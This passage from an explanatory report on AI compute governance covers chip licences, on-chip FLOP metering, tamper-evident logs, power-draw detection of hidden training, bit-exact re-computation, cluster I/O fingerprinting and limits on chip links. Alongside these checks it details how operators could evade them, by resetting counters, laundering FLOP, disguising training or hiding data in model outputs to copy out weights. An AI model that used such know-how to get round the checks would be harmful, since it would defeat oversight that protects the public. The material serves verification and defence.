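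The chip would also have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces for each renewal, according to Petrie. That seems low for the largest version of the design, since 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. A network could easily carry either amount, but a data centre that keeps its machines disconnected for security has reason to object. The nonces are random numbers, which look the same as encrypted data, so its staff could not easily tell whether the chip was sending out anything else.

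### How much a thief could use

Suppose thieves take 10,000 chips just after their owner has renewed every licence for 90 days. If the authority issues no more licences, the thieves get at most 10,000 × 90 = 900,000 chip-days. At 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, that is about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is several times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and not far below the 10^26 in the former US reporting rule. Real training would get less out of the chips, because they spend some of their time waiting for one another.

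Shorter licences reduce the loss in direct proportion:

| Licence length | Most the thieves could use | Equivalent computation | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 900,000 chip-days | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 |
| 30 days | 300,000 chip-days | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 |
| 7 days | 70,000 chip-days | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 52 |
| 1 day | 10,000 chip-days | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 365 |

These are upper limits, and the actual loss depends on how the thieves move the chips. In Petrie's firmware design, unplugging a chip erases the rest of its current licence, so thieves who carried away running machines could use only the spare licences that the chips had stored but not yet started. In the embedded design they would get nothing, because every counter returns to zero and the blocks need licences for new nonces. Someone who took over a running data centre would get the full 900,000 chip-days, as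 would a dishonest owner who shipped the chips before activating their licences.

A dishonest owner can also keep applying for licences. The smuggler with the Malaysian shell company could have kept requesting them for the 2,400 chips after sending the chips to China, and could easily have forwarded the signed licences. Petrie's design relies on the authority noticing, perhaps through a surprise inspection, and refusing to renew. If the authority took a year to notice, the smuggler would get 450 days of use with 90-day licences and 371 with seven-day licences. Short licences therefore help much more against a theft that the owner reports the same day than against a fraud that goes unnoticed for a long time. To catch the fraud sooner, the authority would have to inspect more often or tie each renewal to evidence of the chip's location.

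Short licences mean more paperwork for honest owners and more chances for a renewal to fail. A cluster of 100,000 chips with seven-day licences needs 5.2 million renewals a year. Software can handle most of this, but a training run depends on all its chips working together. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, about ten chips in the cluster would stop every week, and each could hold up the rest until the operators replaced it. The embedded design also needs a separate licence for each block on a chip. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the authority would have to sign a billion licences each time the cluster renewed.

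Air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, can also use licences. In the firmware design, staff would collect the chips' ID numbers, send them to the authority, by email if necessary, and then carry the licences in on a storage device. Because the IDs don't change, staff could bring in a year's licences at once, if the authority were willing to issue that many. A design based on nonces is more awkward because staff would have to carry new data out of the building for every renewal, and again after any power cut.

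The authority itself might also go offline. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore communications, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. But while a site with three days of allowance left can survive a three-day outage, someone who seizes it while it's running also gets three days of computation. If the design uses nonces, a power cut during the outage would stop the site's chips until the authority came back.

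*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using licences to halt AI development in an emergency. The amount of licensed time already issued also limits how quickly this could work. If the authority stopped issuing 90-day licences today, some chips could run for another 90 days, or longer if their owners had stored spares. With one-day licences and no spares, nearly every chip would stop by tomorrow, but a mistake at the authority that interrupted licensing would stop them just as quickly.

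## Can a chip keep a trustworthy count of its own computation?

A licence measured in clock cycles limits how long a chip can run, but the cycles pass whether the chip is multiplying matrices or waiting for data. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the former US reporting rule apply to the total used to train a single model. To check a developer's figure, a regulator would need to know how many operations each chip performed and how many of them went into training that model.

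### What a chip could count

RAND's 2024 report, as Ansari summarises it, found that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink traffic, traffic over PCIe (the connection between the GPU and the CPU) and power consumption. The operation counter is closest to the quantity the law refers to. The instruction count is a poorer guide because one instruction can start a single addition or a block of multiplications. NVLink traffic shows that a chip is exchanging results with neighbouring chips, but not how much arithmetic it did.

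FLOPs can differ in precision. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that an 8-bit operation makes different demands on hardware from a 64-bit one, and that developers had no standard way to report their computation. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore let a developer reach a legal threshold in half the time on the same chips, although each operation would be less precise. The rule has to state which operations count, and how much each one counts, before anyone can build a meter.

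### Counters made for debugging

Chip makers provide performance counters to help programmers find out why their software is slow. Programmers need to start and stop a counter and reset it between tests, but a regulator would not want the chip's owner to have that control. The owner can also change the software on the host computer that reports the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counts.

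O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which the chip signs each measurement, as it signs an attestation report. Signing solves part of the problem, but if the owner resets the counter at noon, a reading signed that evening covers only the afternoon. A trustworthy meter also needs a counter that can only go up (a monotonic counter), held in memory that survives a power cut and that the owner cannot rewrite. The H100's confidential mode doesn't help, because it switches off the performance counters.

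### Three places to put the meter

Ansari distinguishes three architectures for on-chip metering:

| Architecture | Cost | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of security blocks spread across the chip | Under 1% of an H100's area for 10,000 blocks, but requires a new chip design | Redundancy, since no single block is decisive | The blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them |
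| A separate monitoring processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Extra hardware for every chip, and an unknown effect on speed | One small unit is easier to protect physically | Single point of failure |
| Existing performance counters, plus logic to enforce a maximum | Lowest, because the counters are already in the silicon | Could suit cooperative cloud companies soon | The owner can reach the counters through firmware interfaces |

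The security blocks, the embedded off-switches designed by Petrie (2025), limit a chip's computation but keep no record of it. An authority that licenses a chip for a certain number of operations knows that the chip cannot have done more, but not whether it did that many or for which model. The blocks' counters also reset to zero whenever the chip loses power.

The monitoring processor, or guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip, so it needs a way to count the arithmetic done inside the chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest reading the chip's performance counters, scanning the code that the chip runs, or estimating from its power draw. A processor that relied only on the counters would have the same weaknesses they do. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several sources, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of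 them consistently, and they consider power readings difficult to fake without physically altering the machine. They mention an existing prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements.

Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. Neither is ready. Ansari uses CNAS's estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and adds another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

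### A log that shows deletions

A regulator who checks a meter only occasionally also needs a history that the owner cannot edit. A hash-chained log provides one by including in each entry the hash of the previous entry.

Suppose an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data and does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 40% of its peak rate. That is about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The chip records that number on Monday night, and on Tuesday night it records Tuesday's number along with the hash of Monday's entry. Each later entry also includes the hash of the one before it, so if the owner deletes or changes Tuesday's entry, nothing in the log will match the hash stored in Wednesday's.

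The owner could get round this by rewriting Tuesday and recomputing every later hash, which would take a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the chip can keep the latest hash in secure memory or send a signed copy to the regulator. That hash is only 32 bytes, so the rest of the log can sit in ordinary storage. Petrie and Aarne's specification for a guarantee processor fits this arrangement because it calls for enough memory to hold months of logs, and some secure memory for detecting changes to the rest of the memory. The regulator should also send a new nonce when it asks for the latest hash, because otherwise the owner could delete the last few days and present a log that ends on Tuesday.

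Such a log can stay private. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, like an aircraft's black box, it could remain on the device unless an incident gave inspectors a reason to read it. Until then, the regulator would hold only a hash, which reveals nothing practical about the work.

But a hash chain protects only what the chip has recorded. If the owner bypasses the meter for a week, the log will look as if the chip had been switched off. Today's chips lack even a sealed log. Monfared and colleagues note that the H100 has no built-in way to keep one.

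### From one chip to a training run

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which a developer could complete with about 29,000 chips in 100 days. Each chip would contribute about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so its log would look the same as the log of a chip working alone on a small job.

Inspectors could roughly check a whole site's computation by measuring its electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 29,000 of them would need about 20 megawatts, and the run would use nearly 50 gigawatt-hours before cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues say that a few standard meters may be enough to measure a data centre's consumption, but that precise readings for each chip may require changes to the server to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. Inspectors would also need to know how efficiently the chips ran to convert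 energy into FLOP, because a developer could claim poor efficiency to explain the same electricity use with fewer operations.

Adding up every chip's count doesn't show how much computation went into one model either. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says 80% of a data centre is answering users' requests and 20% is training, when the whole site is working on a single training run. The developer might also describe successive stages of one long run as unrelated projects. O'Gara and colleagues add that a developer could split the work among several data centres or cloud companies, so that no one sees the total.

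### Adding up without counting twice

One way around these false descriptions is to attach the count to the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme in which every intermediate result carries a "receipt" showing how much computation went into it. Inspectors could trace the receipts from the finished weights back to the random numbers that training started from.

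Petrie and Aarne work this out for a cluster in which a guarantee processor controls all the data entering and leaving each chip:

1. The operator turns each chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The guarantee processor gives the chip a new session ID and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session known to have contributed and the FLOP count for each.
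4. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are new to it. Where it already has a figure for a session, it keeps the higher one.

The processors must keep a separate figure for each session because data moves back and forth during training. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back:

| Event | Log for chip A | Log for chip B | If each chip kept only one total |
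|---|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 | A has 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and does 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The separate figures add up to the correct 3,000, while the single total counts A's first 2,000 twice. Data leaving the cluster can carry a signed certificate with the detailed log, so someone who later combines two results can see which sessions they share.

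The logs are fairly small. A session ID takes 16 bytes and its count takes 12. An 8-byte count would overflow in about 13 hours at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. For a million chips, the log comes to roughly 30 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne consider insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically send each other. The log would add proportionally more to short messages, but intermediate machines could summarise the logs for groups of chips.

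A chip might also keep computing while it sends a long message, and add the new results to the message after sending its log. To prevent this, the guarantee processor adds an allowance for extra work to the count it sends, and stops the message if the chip exceeds the allowance. The resulting error doesn't build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding successive counts.

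The final total includes all the computation that could have influenced the model, so it can be higher or lower than the amount the developer used to build it. If a chip answered users' requests for a week and then joined the training run without a restart, that week's work would count. The total would leave out failed experiments whose results never left the chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of discarded attempts at generating synthetic training data.

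### Old results disguised as new data

A developer could stop a run just below the limit, save the weights, and load them into a second run as if they were ordinary data. The second run's count would start at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering and propose two defences.

One option is to make the developer explain where the data came from. The guarantee processor hashes any data that enters from outside and records the hash and the amount. An auditor inspects the dataset, perhaps by sampling it, and confirms that the data with that hash came from people and not from an earlier run. Small amounts could enter without an explanation as long as the log kept a running total.

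The other is to delay the use of outside data. The developer would have to prove that the data's hash had existed for some time, for example by pointing to an old entry in a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. Chips working in parallel on one model exchange results constantly, so a delay of even a few seconds might hinder a developer who secretly linked two runs.

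A waiting period does not reveal where the data came from. A developer could train weights on unmetered chips, hold them for three months, and then bring them in with no count, so the delay can slow the developer but not stop them. An audit would work better if the auditor could recognise the data as trained weights.

### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried a method that doesn't rely on a counter, key or firmware. An outsider sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which should be late if the chip is secretly doing other work.

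The researchers built three puzzles that load different parts of the chip. In the first, the GPU guesses inputs until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. The second is a long series of squarings, each needing the previous result, so extra processor cores can't speed it up. The third is multiplying large matrices, the operation that dominates AI work. They ran the first two puzzles on a T4, an older Nvidia GPU, and the third on an H100, in each case while language models ran on the same chip. Larger models generally caused longer delays. The squarings take a fairly predictable time, while solving times for the hash puzzle vary much more because it depends on lucky guesses, so an outsider needs many samples.

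A fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The outsider fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that requires reading the data in a scattered order. An owner who needs the space for a model has to move the data to the server's main memory, which the GPU can reach only through the slower PCIe link. Over 550 measurements, the answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory. When the researchers loaded a language model too large to fit beside the test data, part of the data spilled into main memory, and the delay revealed this.

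The three puzzles run continuously, and over ten minutes they noticeably raised power and memory use. The hash and squaring puzzles also slowed the language models. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it took up three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. An honest user running a large model would therefore fail it too, so it suits a chip that is supposed to be idle better than one doing permitted work.

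None of the tests produces a FLOP count. A late answer shows that other work was competing for the chip at that moment, but not what kind of work it was. The researchers set no formal thresholds for a suspicious delay and did not measure how often their tests would raise a false alarm or miss a cheater. They ran the tests on single GPUs running trained models, not on a cluster during training. Their method for tying an answer to the hardware identifies only the type of GPU, not the individual chip, so an owner could have a spare H100 answer in place of the one being tested. They describe the measurements as statistical signals that might support future enforcement, not as proof that a chip carried out a particular computation.

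## Can hardware evidence show what a chip was used for?

An exact count of a chip's operations would not show whether it had been training a model, answering users' requests or forecasting the weather. To find out, a regulator has to check both declared and undeclared uses, a distinction made by Baker and colleagues. For declared uses, the regulator must confirm that a model came from the stated code and data and that it passes the required tests. For undeclared uses, the regulator must account for the chips in known data centres and search for undisclosed data centres. Hardware evidence can help with all of these tasks except that search.

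### Snapshots and a training transcript

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 scheme checks declared training runs using chips that log hashes of the model weights they hold. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the program, its settings, the training data and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors pick some chips, read the logged hashes, and ask the developer to show where each one belongs in the transcript. They check that the saved weights have that hash, then re-run a short stretch of training from one saved copy to see whether it produces the next. If the developer makes up a transcript for a smaller run, its weights won't match the logged hashes. If the transcript contains the real weights but describes the training falsely, it will fail the re-run.

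Inspectors can work from a small sample because a large run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 29,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors choose 20 chips at random, the chance that none of the 20 was used in the run is about 0.1%. The same inspection would miss a run on 100 chips 98% of the time.

The scheme needs firmware that the owner can't rewrite. It also assumes that a re-run reproduces the original closely enough to compare, and that the developer will let someone see the transcript, which contains its most valuable secrets. Most later proposals try to solve one of these problems.

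### Re-running samples of declared work

Baker and colleagues consider extending attestation to workload certificates, in which the hardware certifies which program and data produced a result. They think checks built into the chip could eventually have the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips already in use might need replacing.

For chips that nobody trusts, Baker and colleagues instead propose repeating part of the work elsewhere. The developer hands over the code, inputs and results of a sample of jobs, and a separate cluster, physically secured by both sides, runs them again. Baker and colleagues list an unsolved problem here too, which is developing tests that recognise code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

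A re-run is most convincing if an honest result repeats exactly, but rounding can prevent this. On a machine that keeps only three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on its circuits, its software and how many requests it is processing together. The same model can therefore give slightly different numbers for the same question. If an auditor has to accept approximate matches, a cheating developer has some room to hide extra computation or secret messages within the accepted error.

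Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation isn't random. Cankaya tested inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, with two widely used, unmodified programs on several types of rented Nvidia GPU. The prompts were typically about 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type, when the GPU type, software, model format and division of work between chips stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models for which the software let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

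An auditor could therefore reproduce an output exactly from five pieces of information:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model between chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests processed together at each step.

Only the last of these changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The rounding errors are then useful evidence, because an operator who misreports the hardware or software will usually get the wrong final digits.

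The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that predicts the rounding on an ordinary CPU, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For one of the model's two main building blocks, the program matched every intermediate value on A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For the more complicated block, it matched all 71 million values compared, at a sequence length of 4,000 tokens.

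This means random checks need little computation. If a developer has falsified 0.1% of its records, re-running 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic would keep about three server CPUs busy each day for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and emulating the GPU's rounding might multiply that by ten or more. Random checks would probably miss rare violations, though, since a sample of 3,200 has only a 0.3% chance of including one forbidden request among a million.

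Cankaya did not test training, which Shavit's scheme is meant to check. Training includes extra steps in which some common software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Predictable alternatives exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them. The emulator also covers only Nvidia chips and a simpler model design than most frontier models use, although Cankaya expects the method to extend to AMD chips and the more complex designs. More fundamentally, a re-run can test only the records the developer has kept. A cluster that answered legitimate requests all day and ran something else at night would pass if the night's work never entered the records.

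### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

A hidden job is of little use to its owner unless its results leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. Because the evidence comes from these links, it does not depend on what firmware the chips run.

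The device hashes the data passing in each direction and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator, called the prover in these schemes, must store the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility. The facility re-runs the work and checks that it produces the recorded output. If data left the cluster and the operator can't explain it with a declared job, the check fails.

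The operator would worry that the verifier had tampered with the device to leak customers' data, and the verifier would worry that the operator had tampered with it to ignore certain traffic. The design addresses both concerns by splitting the light in the optical fibres. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal going to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it contains only the correct hashes. Other splitters let the verifier watch the parts that the operator controls. The two sides therefore don't need a processor that both trust, which is important because a back door added during manufacture would be very hard to find and impossible to patch.

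The device has to remove messages hidden in the form of the traffic as well as in its content. It overwrites fields that network software normally fills with arbitrary numbers, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible. The replacement numbers have to be unpredictable for security, but neither side can be allowed to choose them, so each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

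Information could still be hidden, mostly in the variation in the model's own answers. Cankaya and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, even when a verifier re-runs the answers, the differences it tolerates leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cheater controls every output of a fully occupied cluster. Exact re-computation would remove most of this capacity, so the two proposals depend on each other.

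Nobody has validated the full design on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single data-centre link commonly carries 100 gigabits per second. They note that network engineers have already built traffic-cleaning devices that work at that speed, and they expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration. The scheme also assumes that the device sits on the only data connection out of the building, so someone has to guard against radio transmitters and other hidden connections. It doesn't stop hidden computation either, so someone who needed only a short answer from a long secret job, such as whether a design works, might still get it out. For that case, they rely on measurements inside the cluster.

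### Telling training from other work by its power draw

Training draws power in a different pattern from inference. To train on a piece of text, a chip first runs the model forwards, as it does when answering a request. It then runs backwards through the model to work out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, and finally updates them. When many chips train together, they also pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second.

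Researchers had already distinguished AI work from other computing when nobody was trying to hide it, and studies in 2026 considered cases where someone was. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, a later version of the H100, and sampled the current ten million times a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also measured an H200's current, but compared it only with recordings of permitted work. For *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre's electricity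 supply.

| Study | Hardware and data | Detection | False alarms | Against an owner trying to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together; 1,404 runs | 98.2% of readings classified correctly | 3.06% | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% when the evader had studied an earlier classifier |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% classified correctly as training, inference or other work | Part of the 3% total error | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
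| Kimpson | One H200; 62 runs, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Same rate for five disguises, none of them adapted to the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre, five-minute recordings | At least 96% | 1% | Seven of eight disguises failed; the eighth hid up to 73% of recordings, but a day's monitoring caught at least 87% of runs |

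The ordinary detection rates are all high, so the last column matters most. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which one side invented disguises and the other retrained the classifier. The original classifier, trained only on ordinary work, caught none of the runs that used certain disguises. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it caught them all. Regulators would be somewhere in between, since they could prepare for known disguises but not for the next new one, so the researchers tested each family of disguises on a classifier that had not been trained on it.

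Rahman and Tajdari compare the case behind the 43–87% range to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier and designing its work to get around it. A national regulator might keep its monitoring software secret, but rival governments would find that harder because each would want to inspect the software before accepting it in its own data centres.

Disguising training also makes it less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests on four of the models, disguised training ran 28% to 69% slower than normal. In the simulated data centre, the only disguise that worked required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result in small-scale training. That would be a heavy burden on a frontier run that already occupies tens of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs at once, because the traffic between chips provides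 additional clues. Those experiments used at most eight GPUs, so they only suggest what would happen in a large cluster.

False alarms could overwhelm the inspectors long before that. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a regulator watching 100,000 honest chips would flag about 3,000 of them in every half-minute reading. Even at the rate in Kimpson's test, one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the same cluster would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. A regulator could require stronger evidence before acting, such as many chips raising alarms together, but the studies on real chips did not test such a rule at anything near that scale. A single meter for a whole building avoids most of this problem.

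### Where the measurement comes from

Rahman and Tajdari's method is cheap because every chip already reports the readings. A cloud company could use it to monitor customers who don't control the machine's underlying software. An owner who controls the whole machine could forge the readings, as they could the performance counters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their result holds against such an owner only if the chip can read its sensors without tampering, sign the readings with a hardware key and a nonce, and prove the monitoring program is genuine.

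A probe outside the chip removes the need to trust the chip, but someone has to protect the probe, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. Their classifier also may not work well on other setups. Kimpson tested two published versions of it on recordings from another H200 setup running a much smaller model. One version detected all the runs that hid training alongside inference, but it also labelled every sample of permitted prompt processing as training. The other labelled few of those samples as training but completely missed one of the hidden runs. A regulator could not have predicted from either version which mistake it would make.

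Kimpson's own method does not need examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip doing each kind of work the operator has declared, and the detector flags anything that looks different. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds. To evade detection, a hidden job has to resemble particular declared work, which is harder than not resembling training. But an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so undeclared scientific computing also triggered it.

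The recordings are the detector's weak point. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the detector may raise alarms constantly, as it did for 99.97% of idle time in one test, which makes the mistake obvious. If the operator contaminates the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training yet still appear to work, because it raises no alarms during permitted work. Inspectors can test it by running known training on the chip, but Kimpson found that a contaminated detector can pass even that test. A detector that relied on recordings from a single day also raised alarms for 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

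Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and left out the type of disguise that had caused the most trouble in the other two studies. A company serving dozens of models to millions of users would need recordings of every model, and the study did not measure how the resources required would grow.

Sampling the simulated meter twice a second was enough. The tracking method follows the once-a-second rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, which a search for one fixed frequency would miss. Kimpson and colleagues say their method detects a repeating schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. They generated both the training and inference signals from a mathematical model and chose the strength of the inference signal, so results at a real multi-GPU site could be better or worse.

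### How much hidden work a meter can rule out

Detecting training is easier than putting an upper limit on how much undeclared computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much could have happened without making a chip's total energy use look suspicious. This is hard to determine because the energy used per operation varies. On an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, the researchers measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format but also on the numbers themselves.

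Suppose the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic. That work alone could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the meter shows 2.19 but the declared work used only 1.10, the remaining 1.09 could have powered hidden 8-bit operations, which can use as little as 0.51 each. From the meter reading alone, the verifier therefore can't rule out about two hidden operations for every declared one, as long as the chip had time for them.

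Given the chip's limited time and uncertain idle power, a cheater could hide work equal to at most 1.16 times what the chip could do in the same period at the declared precision. This upper limit assumes that everything favours the cheater at once. In an actual test, cheating runs that used the same total energy as honest runs hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

Re-running the declared work on similar hardware would measure its real energy use and lower the limit to about 0.34. But this works only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation, and there is no ready method for measuring it. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. The limit would be 0.059 if hidden work also had to resemble the two realistic AI workloads that the researchers measured, and the chip's idle power had a narrower range. A meter alone can't confirm a developer's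 FLOP total with any precision, though it could still show that a site had been training when it claimed to be serving users.

### Checking without seeing the weights or data

Power and temperature readings contain no weights, prompts or program code, so a regulator could use them to judge whether a chip was training, or whether it departed from its declared work, without the developer handing over anything confidential. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of models from a GPU's physical emissions, and other side-channel attacks that reconstructed users' text. A fast probe beside a competitor's chip could therefore be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still reached about 95% accuracy when they kept only one in every 256 samples, so inspectors might manage with a slower probe, although the test did not measure how much a slower recording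 would still reveal. A meter that takes two readings a second for an entire building should reveal far less.

Hashes keep a developer's records private until the verifier wants to check one. Checking a record by exact re-computation requires the exact weights and the users' prompts. Cankaya and colleagues would send these only to a secure facility that reports whether the check passed, while Baker and colleagues want small clusters that both sides can physically secure. Such a facility would have to keep the weights from the verifier and stop the developer from faking the result.

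Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, might remove the need to send the data anywhere. Cankaya reports significant progress in applying them to language models, and they too depend on getting the same numbers every time. They can establish that a stated model produced a stated answer, but Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which a hollow model passed such a proof using little compute.

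None of these measurements is enough to check compliance with rules about content. To check that a developer left pathogen data out of a training set, or that a finished model fails a test of weapons knowledge, someone has to run a test on the data or weights themselves. Baker and colleagues propose running these tests inside secure clusters too, releasing the results but not the model. They list building those clusters as future work.

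## Would limiting the links between chips prevent large training runs?

A chip answering users' requests exchanges data with far fewer chips than one in a frontier training run. Several proposals would therefore slow a chip's links to the outside without reducing its computing speed, so that most chips could not take part in a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one reason to prefer this to checking declared work. Chips with slow outside links could not have contributed much to a larger run, so their operators don't have to account for every operation and inspectors don't have to read any code.

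### What chips send each other

Developers usually split training in two ways at once. Under model parallelism, each chip holds part of the model, such as a few of its layers, and passes intermediate results to the chip that holds the next part. Under data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and train on different text. After every step, the groups average their updates (the changes each has computed for the weights) so that the copies stay identical.

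A full set of updates is as large as the model, so a trillion weights stored in two bytes each would produce 2 terabytes of updates. A group of chips that could send 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s) would need 20 seconds to send them, and a group limited to 1 GB/s would need 33 minutes. Over 100,000 training steps, the exchanges alone would take 23 days at the faster speed and more than six years at the slower one. Large clusters take much less than 20 seconds per exchange because they spread it over thousands of links.

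Inference doesn't use data parallelism. Groups of chips that answer different users have nothing to average, so only text must enter or leave each group. If each of 128 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the whole group would send out roughly 1 megabyte per second (MB/s), a thousandth of what a 1 GB/s link could carry.

### A fixed set of partners

RAND's Fixed Set design uses this difference by giving each chip a preauthorised group of chips, called a pod, with which it can communicate quickly, and slowing its links to everything else. Ansari traces one version, with a limit below 1 GB/s outside the pod, to the Commerce Department's request for public comment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives a pod of 128 chips as an example.

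A pod of that size could answer requests, train small models and adapt existing ones. If each of its H100s performed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the pod alone would take about six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and 62 years to reach 10^26. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets as one way to limit their usefulness in restricted regions. If chips were sold this way, the 2,400 that the shell company in Malaysia sent to China would have arrived as 19 separate pods, each still useful for inference.

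O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips in a pod use a hardware root of trust to test their own connections, and shut down if someone changes their firmware or adds a chip. They also describe a looser design, in which each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its partners and a regulator can raise or lower the number of partners allowed. Either design has to let owners replace broken chips, which are common in large clusters. This is harder in the first design, where the set of chips is fixed, because a procedure for adding a replacement could also let an owner add an extra chip.

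A treaty could instead limit the network around the chips. Operators would connect pods of chips with slow equipment, and inspectors would check the cables and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that this would take one to two years to develop, compared with three to five for limits built into chips, which would also require new hardware. But these measures would not constrain smuggled chips, because the new owners could connect them however they liked.

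Attackers also need to compromise fewer chips to get around link limits than under offline licensing, where they have to unlock every chip they want to use. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between pods, carrying only the averaged updates while all the other chips stayed within the limits. Data might also reach another pod through the PCIe connection to the CPU, though more slowly.

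### Groups formed by encryption

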